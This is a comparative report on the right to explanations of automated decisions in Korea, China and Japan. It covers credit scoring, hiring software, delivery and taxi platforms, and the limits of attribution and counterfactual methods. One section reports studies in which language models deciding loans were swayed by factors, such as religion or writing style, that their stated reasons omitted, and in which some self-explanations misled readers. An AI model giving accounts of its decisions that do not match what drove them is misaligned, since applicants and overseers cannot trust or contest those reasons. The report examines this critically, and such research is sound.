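Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, in force since 2021, applies to large online shopping malls, app stores and advertising services that the government designates. A general online shopping mall qualifies if its annual sales in Japan are at least 300 billion yen, a threshold that Amazon and Rakuten meet.

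A designated platform must give a general explanation of how it ranks products by disclosing the main factors, including whether paying for advertising affects the order. A seller on Rakuten can find out, for example, whether reviews or delivery times matter, but not how much each one counts.

The law comes closer to requiring an individual explanation when a platform acts against a particular seller. If the platform refuses part of its service to an existing seller, it must disclose what it is refusing and why. If it drops the seller completely, it must normally give notice and reasons 30 days in advance. There are exceptions, but the potter would usually learn the reason in time to object or move the shop elsewhere. A Korean courier, by contrast, has to request an explanation after the suspension.

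The law protects businesses that trade through the platform and, to a lesser extent, its customers. It doesn't cover delivery platforms, so it doesn't help a suspended courier. It doesn't cover restaurant review sites either, although a restaurant has sued one, Tabelog, over its ratings. The government wanted to correct the imbalance of power between huge platforms and small sellers. The imbalance between a bank and a borrower is arguably just as large, but no comparable law requires the bank to explain why it refused a loan.

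### What does the AI Promotion Act let the government do?

The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. One of its principles is that the government should take measures to make the development and use of AI transparent. Chambers describes the Act as a statement of the government's overall stance that sets no specific duties or penalties for companies.

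The Act lets the government study cases in which improper AI use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Companies are supposed to cooperate. If many job applicants complained about the same interview software, the government could investigate and advise the vendor to change it. But the Act gives the government no power to fine the vendor, and the applicants have no right to an investigation or to its results. 高野 and colleagues think it is too early to tell how much the Act will affect companies.

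So far, the Act may have done more for developers than for the people AI is used on. In December 2025, the cabinet adopted a national plan under the Act that called for an early bill to ease the consent rules for AI development. Parliament passed the bill seven months later.

### What do the AI Guidelines for Business ask for?

Japan's most detailed expectations are in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. Version 1.1, from March 2025, divides companies into three roles. A lender that builds its own model and uses it to screen applicants can have all three, so the guidelines still apply to it, whereas a Korean lender that develops its own AI might fall outside the AI Basic Act.

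| Role | Example | Transparency and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company that trains a model | Keep records of the data and development; inform providers of the model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Provider | A vendor that builds the model into hiring software | Inform customers that the product uses AI, how to use it properly and what risks remain |
| Business user | An employer that screens applicants with the software | Use the product as intended; inform the people it evaluates and answer their questions |

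The last row matters most to an applicant. Under the guidelines, a company that uses AI output to help evaluate individuals should tell them it uses AI, apply human judgement, and account for the evaluation if they ask. This applies even if the software only assists a recruiter, and the applicant needn't show that the effect was significant. On paper, the guidelines therefore cover the applicants whom Korean law protects least.

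The guidelines don't set a deadline or list what the explanation must contain, and they aren't binding. An employer that ignores them may have to justify itself to its customers or investors, but ignoring them doesn't break any law.

### What would good practice in hiring look like?

Japanese employers have traditionally had a lot of freedom in hiring. In a 1975 case about a nurse whom a hospital had declined to hire, the Tokyo High Court accepted that employers don't have to disclose why they reject an applicant. AI therefore hasn't taken away an explanation that applicants used to receive. The 高野 paper, written in a University of Tokyo training programme, suggests that AI could improve matters, because people can analyse a program's criteria more easily than a recruiter's instincts.

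The paper proposes measures for employers that use AI to evaluate applicants or assign staff to jobs. Before the evaluation, the employer would explain at which stage it uses AI, why it doesn't rely on people alone, and whether the result determines the outcome or only informs a recruiter. It would also disclose any factors applicants wouldn't expect, such as their handwriting or facial features.

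Afterwards, the employer would tell applicants that it had profiled them and give them the result, preferably in words and not just as a score. Applicants who found a mistake could ask for a new evaluation, but to keep the workload manageable, they would have to point out what was unreasonable. If the employer had rejected someone because of a biased system, it could pay compensation or offer them the job after all. The authors cite the Japanese medical schools that admitted additional students after a scandal over unfair entrance exams.

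They also want a person to be involved whenever the result goes against the applicant's wishes. SoftBank screens written applications in roughly this way. The software can pass an application by itself, but staff read the ones it doesn't pass. This is a good use of staff time, since few applicants will complain about passing, but it is a safeguard only if the staff are willing to overrule the software.

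The authors present all this as a set of options for employers, and they expect employers to act largely out of self-interest. Japan is short of workers, and applicants may avoid companies that evaluate them in ways they dislike. Employees can also push back, as a union did when it challenged IBM Japan over AI in pay reviews. The argument is plausible for sought-after graduates but much weaker for borrowers with poor credit records, whom lenders aren't competing to attract.

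### Is guidance enough?

The main arguments for guidance are that it can be changed quickly and costs little to follow. The ministries issued three versions of the AI guidelines within a year, while the APPI amendment took more than two and a half years from the start of the review to passage, and most of it is still not in force. A statute written in 2020 might have required explanations that suited simple scoring formulas but not language models. Guidance also lets a small shop do less than a large bank. The Institute of Administrative Management's panel favoured starting with guidance for similar reasons, but thought legislation would be needed in the longer term. It also warned that many overlapping guidelines could become confusing.

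However, guidance is voluntary, and the companies that treat people worst are the least likely to follow it. If the lender ignores the designer's request for reasons, there is no legal duty the designer can cite to a regulator. The designer could sue for damages and argue that ignoring the guidelines was careless, but would have to prove harm without knowing how the lender reached its decision. Consumer groups can't easily step in either, because the PPC dropped its proposal to let them seek injunctions under the APPI.

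Ministries can change guidance quickly, which is a good reason to keep the details out of a statute but doesn't justify having no statutory right. Parliament could require companies to tell people when AI helps to evaluate them and to explain the result on request, and leave the contents of the explanation to the ministries' guidelines. The business-user section of the AI guidelines already has most of the wording needed. The cost would probably be modest, judging by how rarely Koreans have used their right against credit bureaus.

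## What would a useful explanation of one refused loan say?

A useful explanation would show the applicant which facts led to the refusal and what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. But even a very simple scoring formula allows several accurate explanations that suggest different changes to the applicant, and the laws of Korea, China and Japan don't settle which one a lender should give.

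### An invented case

This invented example is much simpler than a real scoring system. A lender's software starts every applicant at 600 points and approves anyone with at least 560. The score depends only on whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether their credit history is shorter than two years.

| Missed payment | Short credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 600 | Approve |
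| Yes | No | 570 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 580 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 520 | Refuse |

The applicant has both problems, so they score 520 and the software refuses the loan. A missed payment alone lowers the score by 30 points and a short history alone lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 80 instead of 50. A lender might have a good reason for this, since someone who has missed one payment in twenty years is probably a safer borrower than someone who has missed one of their first six.

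The extra 30 points come from the combination, so it isn't obvious how many points each fact cost the applicant.

### Dividing up the lost points

Shapley attribution is a common way to work out how much each fact about an applicant lowered their score. It uses a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. The lender adds the facts one at a time and notes how much each one changes the score. It does this for every possible order of the facts (two orders if there are two facts), then averages the changes for each fact.

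| Order | Change from the missed payment | Change from the short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 600 to 570: −30 | 570 to 520: −50 | −80 |
| Short history first | 580 to 520: −60 | 600 to 580: −20 | −80 |
| Average | −45 | −35 | −80 |

The missed payment therefore accounts for 45 of the lost points and the short history for 35. In effect, the method splits the extra 30 points equally, adding 15 to what each fact would take off the score on its own.

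*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed this method for the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. The parts always add up to the whole difference, so the lender never counts the same points twice.

However, the result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The table uses someone with neither problem, who scores 600. The lender could instead choose an approved applicant who scores 580, with an equally short history but no missed payment. The two people differ only in the missed payment, so it accounts for all 60 points between them. If the lender chooses an approved applicant who scores 570, with a missed payment but a long history, the short history accounts for all 50 points.

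The arithmetic is exact each time, but as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, an exact total doesn't show that the lender made an appropriate comparison. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly compare applicants with someone whose record is close to the best possible. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prefer someone close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know why they fell short of it. This is generally sensible, but here the closest approved applicant is the one with 570 points, so the lender would blame the short history alone, and the applicant wouldn't learn that the missed payment mattered just as much to the outcome.

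### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. In this case, the applicant would have scored 580 without the missed payment or 570 with a longer history, and either score would have got them the loan.

The applicant is 40 points short of the threshold, but would reach 570 just by waiting until their history is long enough. The attribution gives a different impression. If they take its figure of 35 to be what a longer history would gain them, they will expect to reach only 555 and be refused again. They may conclude that only the missed payment matters, which they can't undo if they really missed it.

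The attribution also leaves out the threshold, so it doesn't show whether fixing one problem would be enough to get the loan. If the lender required 590 points, the missed payment would still account for 45 points and the short history for 35, but fixing only one of them would not be enough. An applicant who waited for a longer history and reapplied would be refused again.

Listing only the largest reasons can make the problem worse. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 units and recent credit enquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley attribution assigns 2 units each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet fixing either of the omitted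 problems would lower the risk by 4 units, more than fixing either of the listed ones. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Counterfactuals have the opposite weakness when several facts are each enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States that has too many assets and owns a suitable home, either of which bars it from the programme. A language model explained the refusal by the assets alone. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. In a similar case, a lender that tested one change at a time would find that neither fact makes any difference, so it has to test combinations as well.

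The lender also has to choose which counterfactual to give. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed these explanations for automated decisions, describes the ideal one as changing the facts as little as possible, but adds that several different ones are often more informative. In the invented case, a counterfactual that mentions only the missed payment would be true but useless, because the applicant cannot undo it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that such explanations also assume that the model will stay the same. An applicant who waits a year for a longer history may find that the lender has since raised its threshold.

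A good letter to the applicant might therefore read:

> We refused your loan because your score was 520 and we require 560. Your score was low because our records show a missed payment in March and a credit history of less than two years. We would have approved the loan if only one of these had applied. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, you can send us proof and we will recalculate your score. If it is right, you will meet our current requirement once your history reaches two years, as long as nothing else changes. We may change our requirements before then.

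The letter leaves out the Shapley figures. They would help the lender's staff or an auditor see what drives scores across thousands of applications, but this applicant does not need them.

### What could the applicant get in Korea, China and Japan?

In all three countries, the applicant would probably receive this letter only if the lender chose to write it. The table assumes that software alone made the decision and that the lender does roughly the least it can defend.

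| Country | Likely answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | The score of 520, the main criteria (repayment record and length of history) and an outline of the data used | The threshold, the effect of the combination, and the fact that either change would have been enough |
| China | A statement that the lender considered the applicant's repayment record and credit history | The score, the threshold, how each fact counted and what to change |
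| Japan | A copy of the data, showing the missed payment, the age of the accounts and in principle the score | The reasons for the refusal, the threshold and whether software made the decision |

If the missed payment is a mistake, the Korean applicant can learn more from the recalculated score. The new score of 580 would show that the missed payment alone had made the difference. If the data is accurate, the applicant can't find this out in the same way.

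They could also look at the weights that Korean credit bureaus publish. According to Jang, NICE gives repayment history a weight of 28.4% and length of credit history 12.3%, while its competitor KCB uses 21% and 9% for most customers. These general explanations could mislead an applicant like the one in the invented case, who might conclude that repayment matters more than twice as much as length of history. For this applicant, the attribution is 45 points for repayment and 35 for length, and either change would have been enough for approval.

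People with short credit histories seem to want individual answers. Jang reports that they filed 82 objections to their credit scores between 2020 and 2022, and that none succeeded. But 28 of the objections questioned the basis for the current rating and 20 asked how to improve it, so a decent explanation might have satisfied many of these people.

In China, the right to refuse a decision made by software alone may help the applicant more than the explanation, since a loan officer might be more lenient about one missed payment. The explanation could be harder to assess than in the invented case. Wang describes Chinese credit models that also use data from online shopping and social networks, so an explanation that lists two familiar factors may omit others that mattered.

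The Japanese applicant has to hope that the lender follows the government's voluntary guidelines, in which case it could send the letter above.

### What if a language model makes the decision?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model. The lender gives the model the application and asks it to approve or refuse the loan and explain why. The output is a refusal that cites the missed payment and the short history.

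Anyone who had the four scores could use the formula to check this explanation. A language model has no such table. It generates its reasons the same way as the rest of its text, by producing words likely to follow what came before, and nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons match what led to the decision. Missed payments are a very common reason for refusing loans, so a model could cite one even if something else was decisive.

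For similar reasons, the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations of themselves come from real introspection. It adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invented case. The researchers had seven language models decide up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Each application came in two versions that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. The researchers compared the approval rates and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited the difference in cases where the decision changed. They counted a factor as hidden if the model cited it in no more than 30% of these cases.

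Hidden factors affected the loan decisions of all seven models. Five approved women slightly more often than men, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion had changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude treated the debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

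These effects are small, so the hidden factors made no difference to most applicants. Another language model wrote the different versions and may have changed more than intended, although the researchers discarded 42% of the planned factors because of such problems. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, a person whose loan depended on their writing style would have received an explanation about debt and could not have known it was wrong.

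#### Do models know what would change their answer?

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals about their own predictions. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

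When asked simply for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. This is like telling a refused borrower that a perfect record and a huge salary would have got them the loan. When asked for the *smallest* change, the models usually gave one that was too small, which would leave a borrower refused again. The share of changes that worked in the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and across three tasks the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

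Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, a model's edits reversed its own answer 12 percentage points more often. But when the researchers had the models identify their key reasons first, the explanations became more convincing and less accurate, because the edits matched human reasons more closely but reversed the models' answers less often.

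Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. Small open models chose between possible answers to a question and named a fact that a rejected answer lacked. Rastogi then added that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect.

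#### The case for models' explanations

The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about how it reaches its own answers.

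However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations (about 7% for the most capable models) led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

A method whose explanations are usually informative but badly misleading one time in fourteen can be very useful to a developer who studies thousands of them. It is much less useful to a borrower who receives only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

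### Can a language model at least write the letter?

It is safer for the lender to make the decision with the formula and use a language model to turn the result into readable prose. The text can still be wrong, but the lender can check it against the formula.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small model the four factors that mattered most in a credit decision and told it whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. This is only one case, and the model was very small by current standards. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared several models and found that the more expensive ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the fewest mistakes. Errors were most common where the data contradicted common sense. In a German credit dataset,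 for example, having no current account counted in an applicant's favour, but models often presented it as a drawback.

Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under fixed rules, such as those for food assistance and student aid. In 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons for the refusal, the best models cited enough of them for the person to get a different result. The smallest models did so in 23% to 70% of these cases. When there were four or more separate reasons, the best models' average fell to 84%. Three of the smaller models averaged 95% when given a complete list of reasons that a program had worked out from the rules.

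A lender should calculate the reasons first and use the model only to phrase them. It should also test whether the advice in the letter would work, because 37% of the explanations that included a complete and correct reason would still have left the person with a refusal.

### What can a lender honestly offer?

A lender that lets a language model decide can't promise that the model's stated reasons are the real ones, but it can offer several other things.

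The lender can show the applicant the documents and data that the model received. The applicant can spot a wrongly recorded missed payment without knowing anything about the model. The lender can also provide the written criteria in its instructions to the model. These show which criteria the model was supposed to apply, but not whether it applied them.

The lender can then test the model by removing the missed payment from the application and running it again, preferably many times because the answers can vary. If the model approved the loan in 18 out of 20 runs without the missed payment and in 2 out of 20 with it, the lender could truthfully report that the missed payment made a large difference. It could base that report on the experiment without relying on the model's explanation of its decision. The lender should also run the kind of test that Arcuschin and colleagues used on many applications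 at once, since nobody would think to check one applicant's writing style.

Finally, the lender can have a loan officer decide the case again, so that the officer's reasons become the reasons for the lender's decision. People also rationalise their choices, but the applicant can question the officer, and the lender can hold the officer to its written criteria. The officer should read the application before the model's explanation, or they may just repeat the explanation.

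It would often be simpler to use the language model only to extract the relevant facts from the applicant's documents, and a scoring formula to make the decision. The lender might lose some accuracy on unusual applications, but it could write the letter above and know that it was true.

### Would explanations reveal trade secrets or help people cheat?

Lenders understandably want to keep their models secret. Jang notes that Korean financial companies treat them as trade secrets, and cites research describing a credit bureau's model as almost the only thing that sets it apart from competitors.

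A counterfactual needn't reveal the model, though. In the invented case, a lender that gave out all four scores would disclose its whole formula, but it could instead tell the applicant only that either change would have been enough. A real model uses many more facts, so one letter reveals very little of it. American lenders have to give the main reasons for refusing credit, and they still develop their own models.

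The objection is stronger when someone can collect explanations in bulk. If a lender's website let anyone test thousands of imaginary applications, a competitor could gradually reconstruct the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* acknowledges a tension between making explanations useful and keeping a model hidden. Lenders could reasonably limit such tools, but the risk of copying doesn't justify refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects.

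The other worry is that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Whether this is a problem depends on which factors the explanation reveals. Nobody can fake a two-year credit history that the lender checks with a bureau, and someone who pays on time to improve their score has become a better borrower. But if a model gives higher scores for formal writing, an applicant can quickly improve their chances without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender should stop using such a factor, because some applicants may discover it even without an explanation, and honest applicants who don't will lose out.

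Secrecy is easier to defend in security and fraud detection, where the person asking may be an attacker. Arunkumar V accepts that full explanations can help an adversary probe a computer system's access rules, but argues that the balance is different for benefit applicants, because each incomplete explanation can lead to another failed application and months without support. An ordinary loan applicant is in a similar position. A lender that suspects fraud can withhold the details that would help a fraudster and still tell the applicant which documents would clear up the suspicion.

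## What explanations do companies actually provide?

In Korea, a card company, a vendor of hiring tests and a taxi platform have each published information about how they explain automated decisions. None tells people in advance how much each criterion counts. The card company and the vendor's clients can give individual results to people who ask, though the answers are probably short.

A useful way to compare such documents is to check whether the company tells people that software makes the decision, names the criteria, gives their weight or order, gives reasons for individual decisions, and offers a way to reach a human. Even documents that do all this are of little use if they are inaccurate, and Korea's privacy regulator has found that many companies' privacy policies don't match their practices.

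### How accurate are Korean privacy policies?

Since September 2023, PIPA has let the PIPC assess the privacy policies that companies must publish. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회 2024년도 개인정보 처리방침 평가 분야 및 평가 대상 선정* (2024) sets out the three criteria: whether a policy properly covers what the law requires (adequacy), is easy to understand (readability) and is easy to find (accessibility). If a policy falls short, the PIPC can recommend improvements and publicise the recommendation.

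The first assessment, in 2024, covered 49 companies in seven fields, including food delivery platforms and AI recruitment. In its announcement of the plan, *개인정보위, 2024년도 개인정보 처리방침 평가계획 확정* (2024), the PIPC acknowledged criticism that privacy policies were hard to understand and did little to protect people's rights in practice. It also noted that only 34.9% of Korean internet users check them.

The companies scored lowest on adequacy, averaging 53.4 out of 100, compared with 60.8 for accessibility and 69.1 for readability, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Commission*. The overall average was 57.9, which is lower than the plain average of the three scores, so the PIPC presumably gave adequacy the most weight. Visitors to a company's website had to scroll 12 times on average to find the policy, and more than 50 times at some online shops. At 72% of the companies, the policy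 differed from how the company collected and managed data.

The 2025 assessment covered 50 services in seven fields: connected cars, educational technology, smart homes, generative AI, telecommunications, booking and customer management, and health apps. A committee of experts scored the policies for adequacy, and a panel of 100 members of the public scored them for readability and accessibility. The average score rose to 71, Digital Today reported. The PIPC's secretary general, Yang Cheong-sam, took the results as confirmation that more companies were reviewing and improving their policies.

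The rise from 57.9 to 71 is weak evidence for this, because the PIPC assessed different fields in the two years. Carmakers and smart-home companies may write better policies than online shops did a year earlier. The PIPC had also distributed a manual and held briefings on its indicators before the second round, so companies knew better what the assessors wanted. Some of the improvement is probably real, and a policy rewritten to please assessors can still be clearer for everyone else. But the PIPC would have to assess the original 49 companies again to find out whether they had improved.

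More worryingly, the 2025 assessment found that the policies often didn't match the services. The purposes, types of data and retention periods that people saw while using a service matched those in its policy in only 53% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 72% from 2024, which counts companies with any discrepancy. The mismatches are a reason to be careful with published explanations. If a platform's policy leaves out some of the data it collects, a courier can't rely on that policy for a complete list of the data behind a suspension.

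The assessors also found that companies dealt with privacy complaints quickly by phone but often answered emails late or not at all, and some sent only an automatic reply. In the 2024 assessment, five of the ten foreign companies that had to appoint a representative in Korea didn't provide a service for complaints and requests to see data. Someone who wants an explanation might therefore do better to phone, although an email makes it easier to prove when they asked.

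#### Did the PIPC assess explanations?

Both assessments examined privacy policies, not answers to people who had asked for an explanation. They may not even have measured how well companies describe their automated decisions in general terms. The PIPC's guideline for writing policies, *개인정보 처리방침 작성지침* (2024), has 23 items, none specifically about automated decisions. The closest covers people's rights and how to exercise them. The guideline also recommends a summary with icons at the top of the policy, showing what data a company processes, whom it shares the data with and which department handles complaints. Automated decisions aren't among the summary's core topics.

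PIPA sets out the duty to publish the criteria and procedures for automated decisions in a separate article from the one on privacy policies, so a company could probably score well in the assessment without explaining its automated decisions. The 2025 round also left out lending, hiring and delivery, where people have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

The PIPC's later work on generative AI has a similar limit. Digital Today reported that the sector was relatively weak on all three criteria, and that the commission met Korean and foreign AI companies to discuss this. Some policies described the data in broad terms, named recipients only as "partners", or explained people's rights only in English. The companies replied that their processing was complex and that it was hard to coordinate with policies set at global headquarters. The meeting was largely about what happens to the text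 users type in, including whether companies train models on it. The PIPC plans to add to its guideline for such companies, which should help people who worry about their prompts but won't necessarily help someone an AI system has turned down.

### What does a lender's request form offer?

BC Card, a Korean card company, has a form for customers who want an explanation of an automated credit evaluation. The form closely follows the Credit Information Act. In it, BC Card offers to explain the result, the main criteria and the data used, and reminds customers of their rights to a correction and a recalculation.

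The form is useful because customers don't need to know the law to use it. They tick the boxes, identify the evaluation and sign. Without it, a customer might just ask why the company had refused them and get a polite reply that leaves out the criteria.

However, customers have to ask BC Card whether it evaluated them automatically. The form doesn't commit BC Card to giving the weight of each criterion, the score the customer needed or a change that would have led to approval, and it sets no deadline for the company's reply. A customer who gets an answer with little detail can ask for a recalculation, but the form doesn't mention a review by a member of staff.

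BC Card lists several grounds for refusing a request. One, reasonably, is that the facts in a requested correction are wrong. Another is that the customer has used these rights three or more times for the same transaction. This rule is presumably meant to stop people from repeating the same request, but it could also affect someone who uses the procedure as intended. A customer might ask for an explanation, discover that their record still showed a debt they had repaid, and have the record corrected and the score recalculated. If they then asked BC Card to explain the new score, this would be their third request. Read literally, the rule would let the company refuse, even though comparing the two scores could show the customer what had made the difference.

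The form also asks customers to let BC Card obtain their credit information from credit bureaus and similar organisations, which may seem odd to people who want to know how the company used the data it already had. Customers can tick a box to refuse, but the form does not state whether the company can still give them a full explanation if they do.

### What can a rejected job applicant expect?

JOBDA, a Korean company that sells hiring tests to employers, changed its product because of Article 37-2. It describes the changes in *업그레이드리포트* (2024), its release notes for clients. The most useful one for applicants is an email template employers can use when an applicant asks them to explain a rejection. The email can include the applicant's total score on JOBDA's AI competency test and whether the system rated their answers as reliable.

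JOBDA first made the template available on 14 March 2024, one day before Article 37-2 took effect. The timing is fairly good evidence that the law changed what companies prepare to tell people. A template also makes it much easier to answer, which matters most for small employers with no legal department. An applicant who would once have received a two-line rejection may now get a score.

The score alone explains little, though. An applicant who learns that they scored 61 and gave reliable answers still doesn't know the pass mark, which abilities the test measured, or which of them lowered the score. If the decision was fully automated and significant, the employer would have to add the other items that PIPA requires. The reliability result may sometimes be more useful. If the system judged the answers unreliable, the applicant can dispute that specific finding, for example by pointing to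 a lost connection halfway through the test.

JOBDA also added text on automated decisions to the privacy policies and consent forms that applicants see. The text defines automated decisions, lists the data that the employer may collect and describes applicants' rights. It also states that applicants can't demand an explanation under these rules if a human took part in the decision. This summarizes the law correctly, but applicants need to know whether a human took part in their own rejection, and they may not be able to tell if the employer uses the standard text unchanged.

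The change to the consent form may also have taken away applicants' strongest right, the right to refuse the result, because clear advance notice removes that right. If JOBDA's text is clear enough, its clients' applicants can now ask only for an explanation or a review. JOBDA presented the new text as a way to comply with the amended law, which requires companies to inform people, and there's no reason to doubt that this was its purpose.

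Applicants might well welcome more than a score. 양승엽, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, writes in *인공지능의 노동법 이슈와 정책 과제* that Korean jobseekers trust AI hiring to be fair but are uneasy because they can't see how it works. 양 suggests recommending that employers give applicants feedback on their results and audit the software for bias. The two measures would work well together, because an applicant can dispute their own result but can't tell from it whether the test disadvantages women or older people.

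### What does a taxi platform tell its drivers?

Uber runs its Korean taxi service through a company called UT. Uber's *Privacy Policy Addendum for Drivers in South Korea* tells drivers that Uber uses their personal data to make automated decisions, such as matching them with passengers based on "availability, proximity, and other factors".

Elsewhere in the addendum, Uber mentions a few of the other factors, such as a driver's preferred destinations and the type of vehicle the passenger requested, but it doesn't rank them. A driver who has waited forty minutes while colleagues nearby get passengers would learn very little from this. The driver was available and close, so the reason must be among the "other factors". The PIPC's guideline tells companies not to end lists of purposes or data with "etc." because this is too vague, and Uber's phrase has the same problem.

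Uber is most specific about human involvement when it removes drivers for safety reasons. It uses customer reports and phone data, which can reveal speeding or harsh braking, to identify drivers who may be unsafe. It may then send them a message or deactivate their account "following human review". This promise matters because deactivated drivers lose their income from the platform.

But Uber promises human review only in the passage on unsafe driving. It also says it deactivates drivers with low ratings and uses data on accounts, devices, locations and trips to detect fraud. It doesn't mention human review in either case, or say how low a rating has to be. Staff may review these cases too, but a driver can't tell from the addendum. Suspended drivers would therefore need to know why Uber suspended them to know whether it had promised them a human review.

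The promise may have some legal force. Under Article 30 of PIPA, if a company's privacy policy differs from its contract with a person, whichever is better for the person applies. If Uber's contract allowed it to deactivate a driver for dangerous driving without any review, the driver could cite the addendum against it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their statements vague, because vague statements give people nothing comparable to rely on.

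The rights section of Uber's addendum lets drivers make requests in writing, by email or by fax. It gives the privacy team's address but doesn't specifically mention asking for an explanation of an automated decision. Drivers also have to read the addendum together with Uber's general privacy notice, which is a lot to expect of someone who has just lost access to work.

The three companies' documents compare as follows.

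| Question | Card company | Hiring tests | Taxi platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people learn that software decides? | If they ask | From standard text, which also covers cases with human involvement | Yes, for matching |
| Do they learn the criteria? | On request | The employer has to supply them | Two, plus "other factors" |
| Do they learn the weight or order? | Not promised | Not part of the template's listed results | No |
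| Do they get individual reasons? | Result, main criteria and outline of data, on request | Total score and reliability of answers, on request | Not offered in the addendum |
| Can they reach a human? | No human review mentioned | They can ask the employer, but no review is described | Review before deactivation for unsafe driving; a privacy email address |

Three documents can't represent all of Korean business, and they serve different purposes. BC Card wrote a form, JOBDA wrote release notes for its clients, and Uber wrote a notice for drivers. It would be unfair to criticize Uber for leaving individual reasons out of a general notice. But none of the three documents gives numerical weights, probably because neither PIPA's decree nor the credit law expressly requires them.

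Companies may explain low-stakes decisions quite well, since it is easier for a company to be open about why someone sees an advert than about why it rejected them. Kakao, which runs Korea's largest messenger, tells users in its guide to personalised advertising that it estimates their age group, gender, region and interests from their behaviour and demographic data.

### What do delivery riders understand about the software?

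Korean delivery platforms have given the public some information about how they assign orders. When Baemin, the largest of them, introduced AI dispatch in parts of Seoul in 2020, it said the factors included the rider's route and the characteristics of the food, according to Kim Cheol-hyun in *Baedal Minjok*. But the riders' main questions were about other matters.

For *The “AI Mode”* (2024), Seonok Lee studied riders in Korea and the Netherlands between December 2023 and July 2024. In Korea, Lee interviewed three riders, a union organiser and two café owners. Lee also read the messages in an open chat group of about 300 Korean riders for two to three hours a day.

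At the time, the Korean apps had two modes. In the general mode, riders could accept or decline each order. In the AI mode, which was on by default, the software assigned orders and riders could not choose. Riders often got bonuses for using the AI mode but rarely for using the general mode. The AI mode mixed good orders with what riders call "shit calls", meaning long trips for little money, often to places they would rather avoid.

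The platforms could block riders for several hours or even days if they repeatedly refused orders. In the chat group, riders often asked how many orders they could refuse before being blocked. Nobody knew, so they compared experiences and reached conflicting conclusions. Many also feared that if they accepted badly paid orders, the software would learn from this and offer them less in future. Lee doesn't establish whether it did, but a rider who believes this may turn down orders they would otherwise have taken.

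One interviewee, a 54-year-old rider called Shin, was impressed by how well the AI mode handled pickups and deliveries but alarmed by how used to it riders were becoming. Others were more relaxed, and some younger riders experimented with the software and shared tips on YouTube. Their videos are a kind of general explanation, made by people who can only observe the system from outside.

Three riders are a very small sample, and two of the Korean interviewees came forward through a labour safety institute, so they may have been more critical than most. The chat group provides broader evidence, but people with complaints are more likely to post. Article 37-2 also took effect midway through the fieldwork, so platforms had little time to respond. The study is therefore better evidence of what riders wanted to know than of how well the law works.

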